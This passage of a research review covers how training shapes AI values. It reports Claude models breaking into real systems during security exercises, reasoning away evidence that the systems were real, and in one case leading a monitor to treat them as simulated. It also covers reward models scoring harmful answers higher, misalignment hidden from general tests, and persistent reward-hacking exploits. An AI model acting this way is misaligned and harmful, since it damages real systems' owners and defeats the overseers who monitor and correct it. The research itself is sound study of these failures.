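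Developers can also reward good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used realistic scenarios to reinforce beneficial traits in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Scores improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in fields the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's values therefore depends greatly on what developers reward, and it need not weaken them.

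### Recklessness in security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found that the models recklessly continued with the task when this could do harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased towards explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

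Unlike the villains of emergent misalignment, the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. One model stopped its attack once it realized that the systems were real, although it continued in most reruns. Another became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The most worrying was Claude Mythos 5, which kept saying that it was in a simulation. Its behavior barely changed when researchers strengthened the evidence against this, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

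People also talk themselves into believing whatever lets them finish a job, so the habit could have come from human writing, but it could equally have come from training that rewards finished tasks. Anthropic investigated and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it.

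In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that adding training environments aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may account for some of the newer models' improvement.

### What moves a value back

If a coding model starts writing worse programs, training can correct it because the programs fail tests, but a change in the model's values may not affect any test result. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows this in reward models, which are trained to score answers and are used to train assistants. After narrow training on harmful data, two reward models scored the harmful answer higher in 86% to 97% of pairs on other subjects, yet lost less than 5.5 points on a general benchmark. An assistant trained on those scores would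 be rewarded for giving harmful advice.

There is also good evidence that imitated values can survive later training, or recover quickly after being damaged. Training on ordinary preference data left most of the models' opinions in place, and the benefits of training on text about well-behaved AI outlasted post-training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code or with the misbehavior. This suggests that the model had kept its ability to act as a decent character, and that training on accurate, careful answers was enough to bring that character back. To that extent, training for competence can restore values, probably because people who write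 careful advice are seldom malicious.

But the recovery may be less complete than it looks. The model that trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that trained on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that its models initially recovered almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' summary, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that harmless follow-up training can hide the problem from general tests but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the original bad data. Cheating may be even harder to remove, since *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that in several cases exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement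 learning than when it had copied them from another model.

All these repairs also require someone to notice the fault and decide what good conduct would be. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not indicate misalignment as severe as that in the security incidents. One kind of monitor Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

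Suppose a model that gives hiring advice has been trained on enough research to represent a firm handshake as a poor predictor of good work, but the people who rate its answers believe it is a good one. Training on their ratings would reward the model for asserting something it represents as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that this could make the model less honest on other subjects, although they did not test ratings or contested beliefs of this kind.
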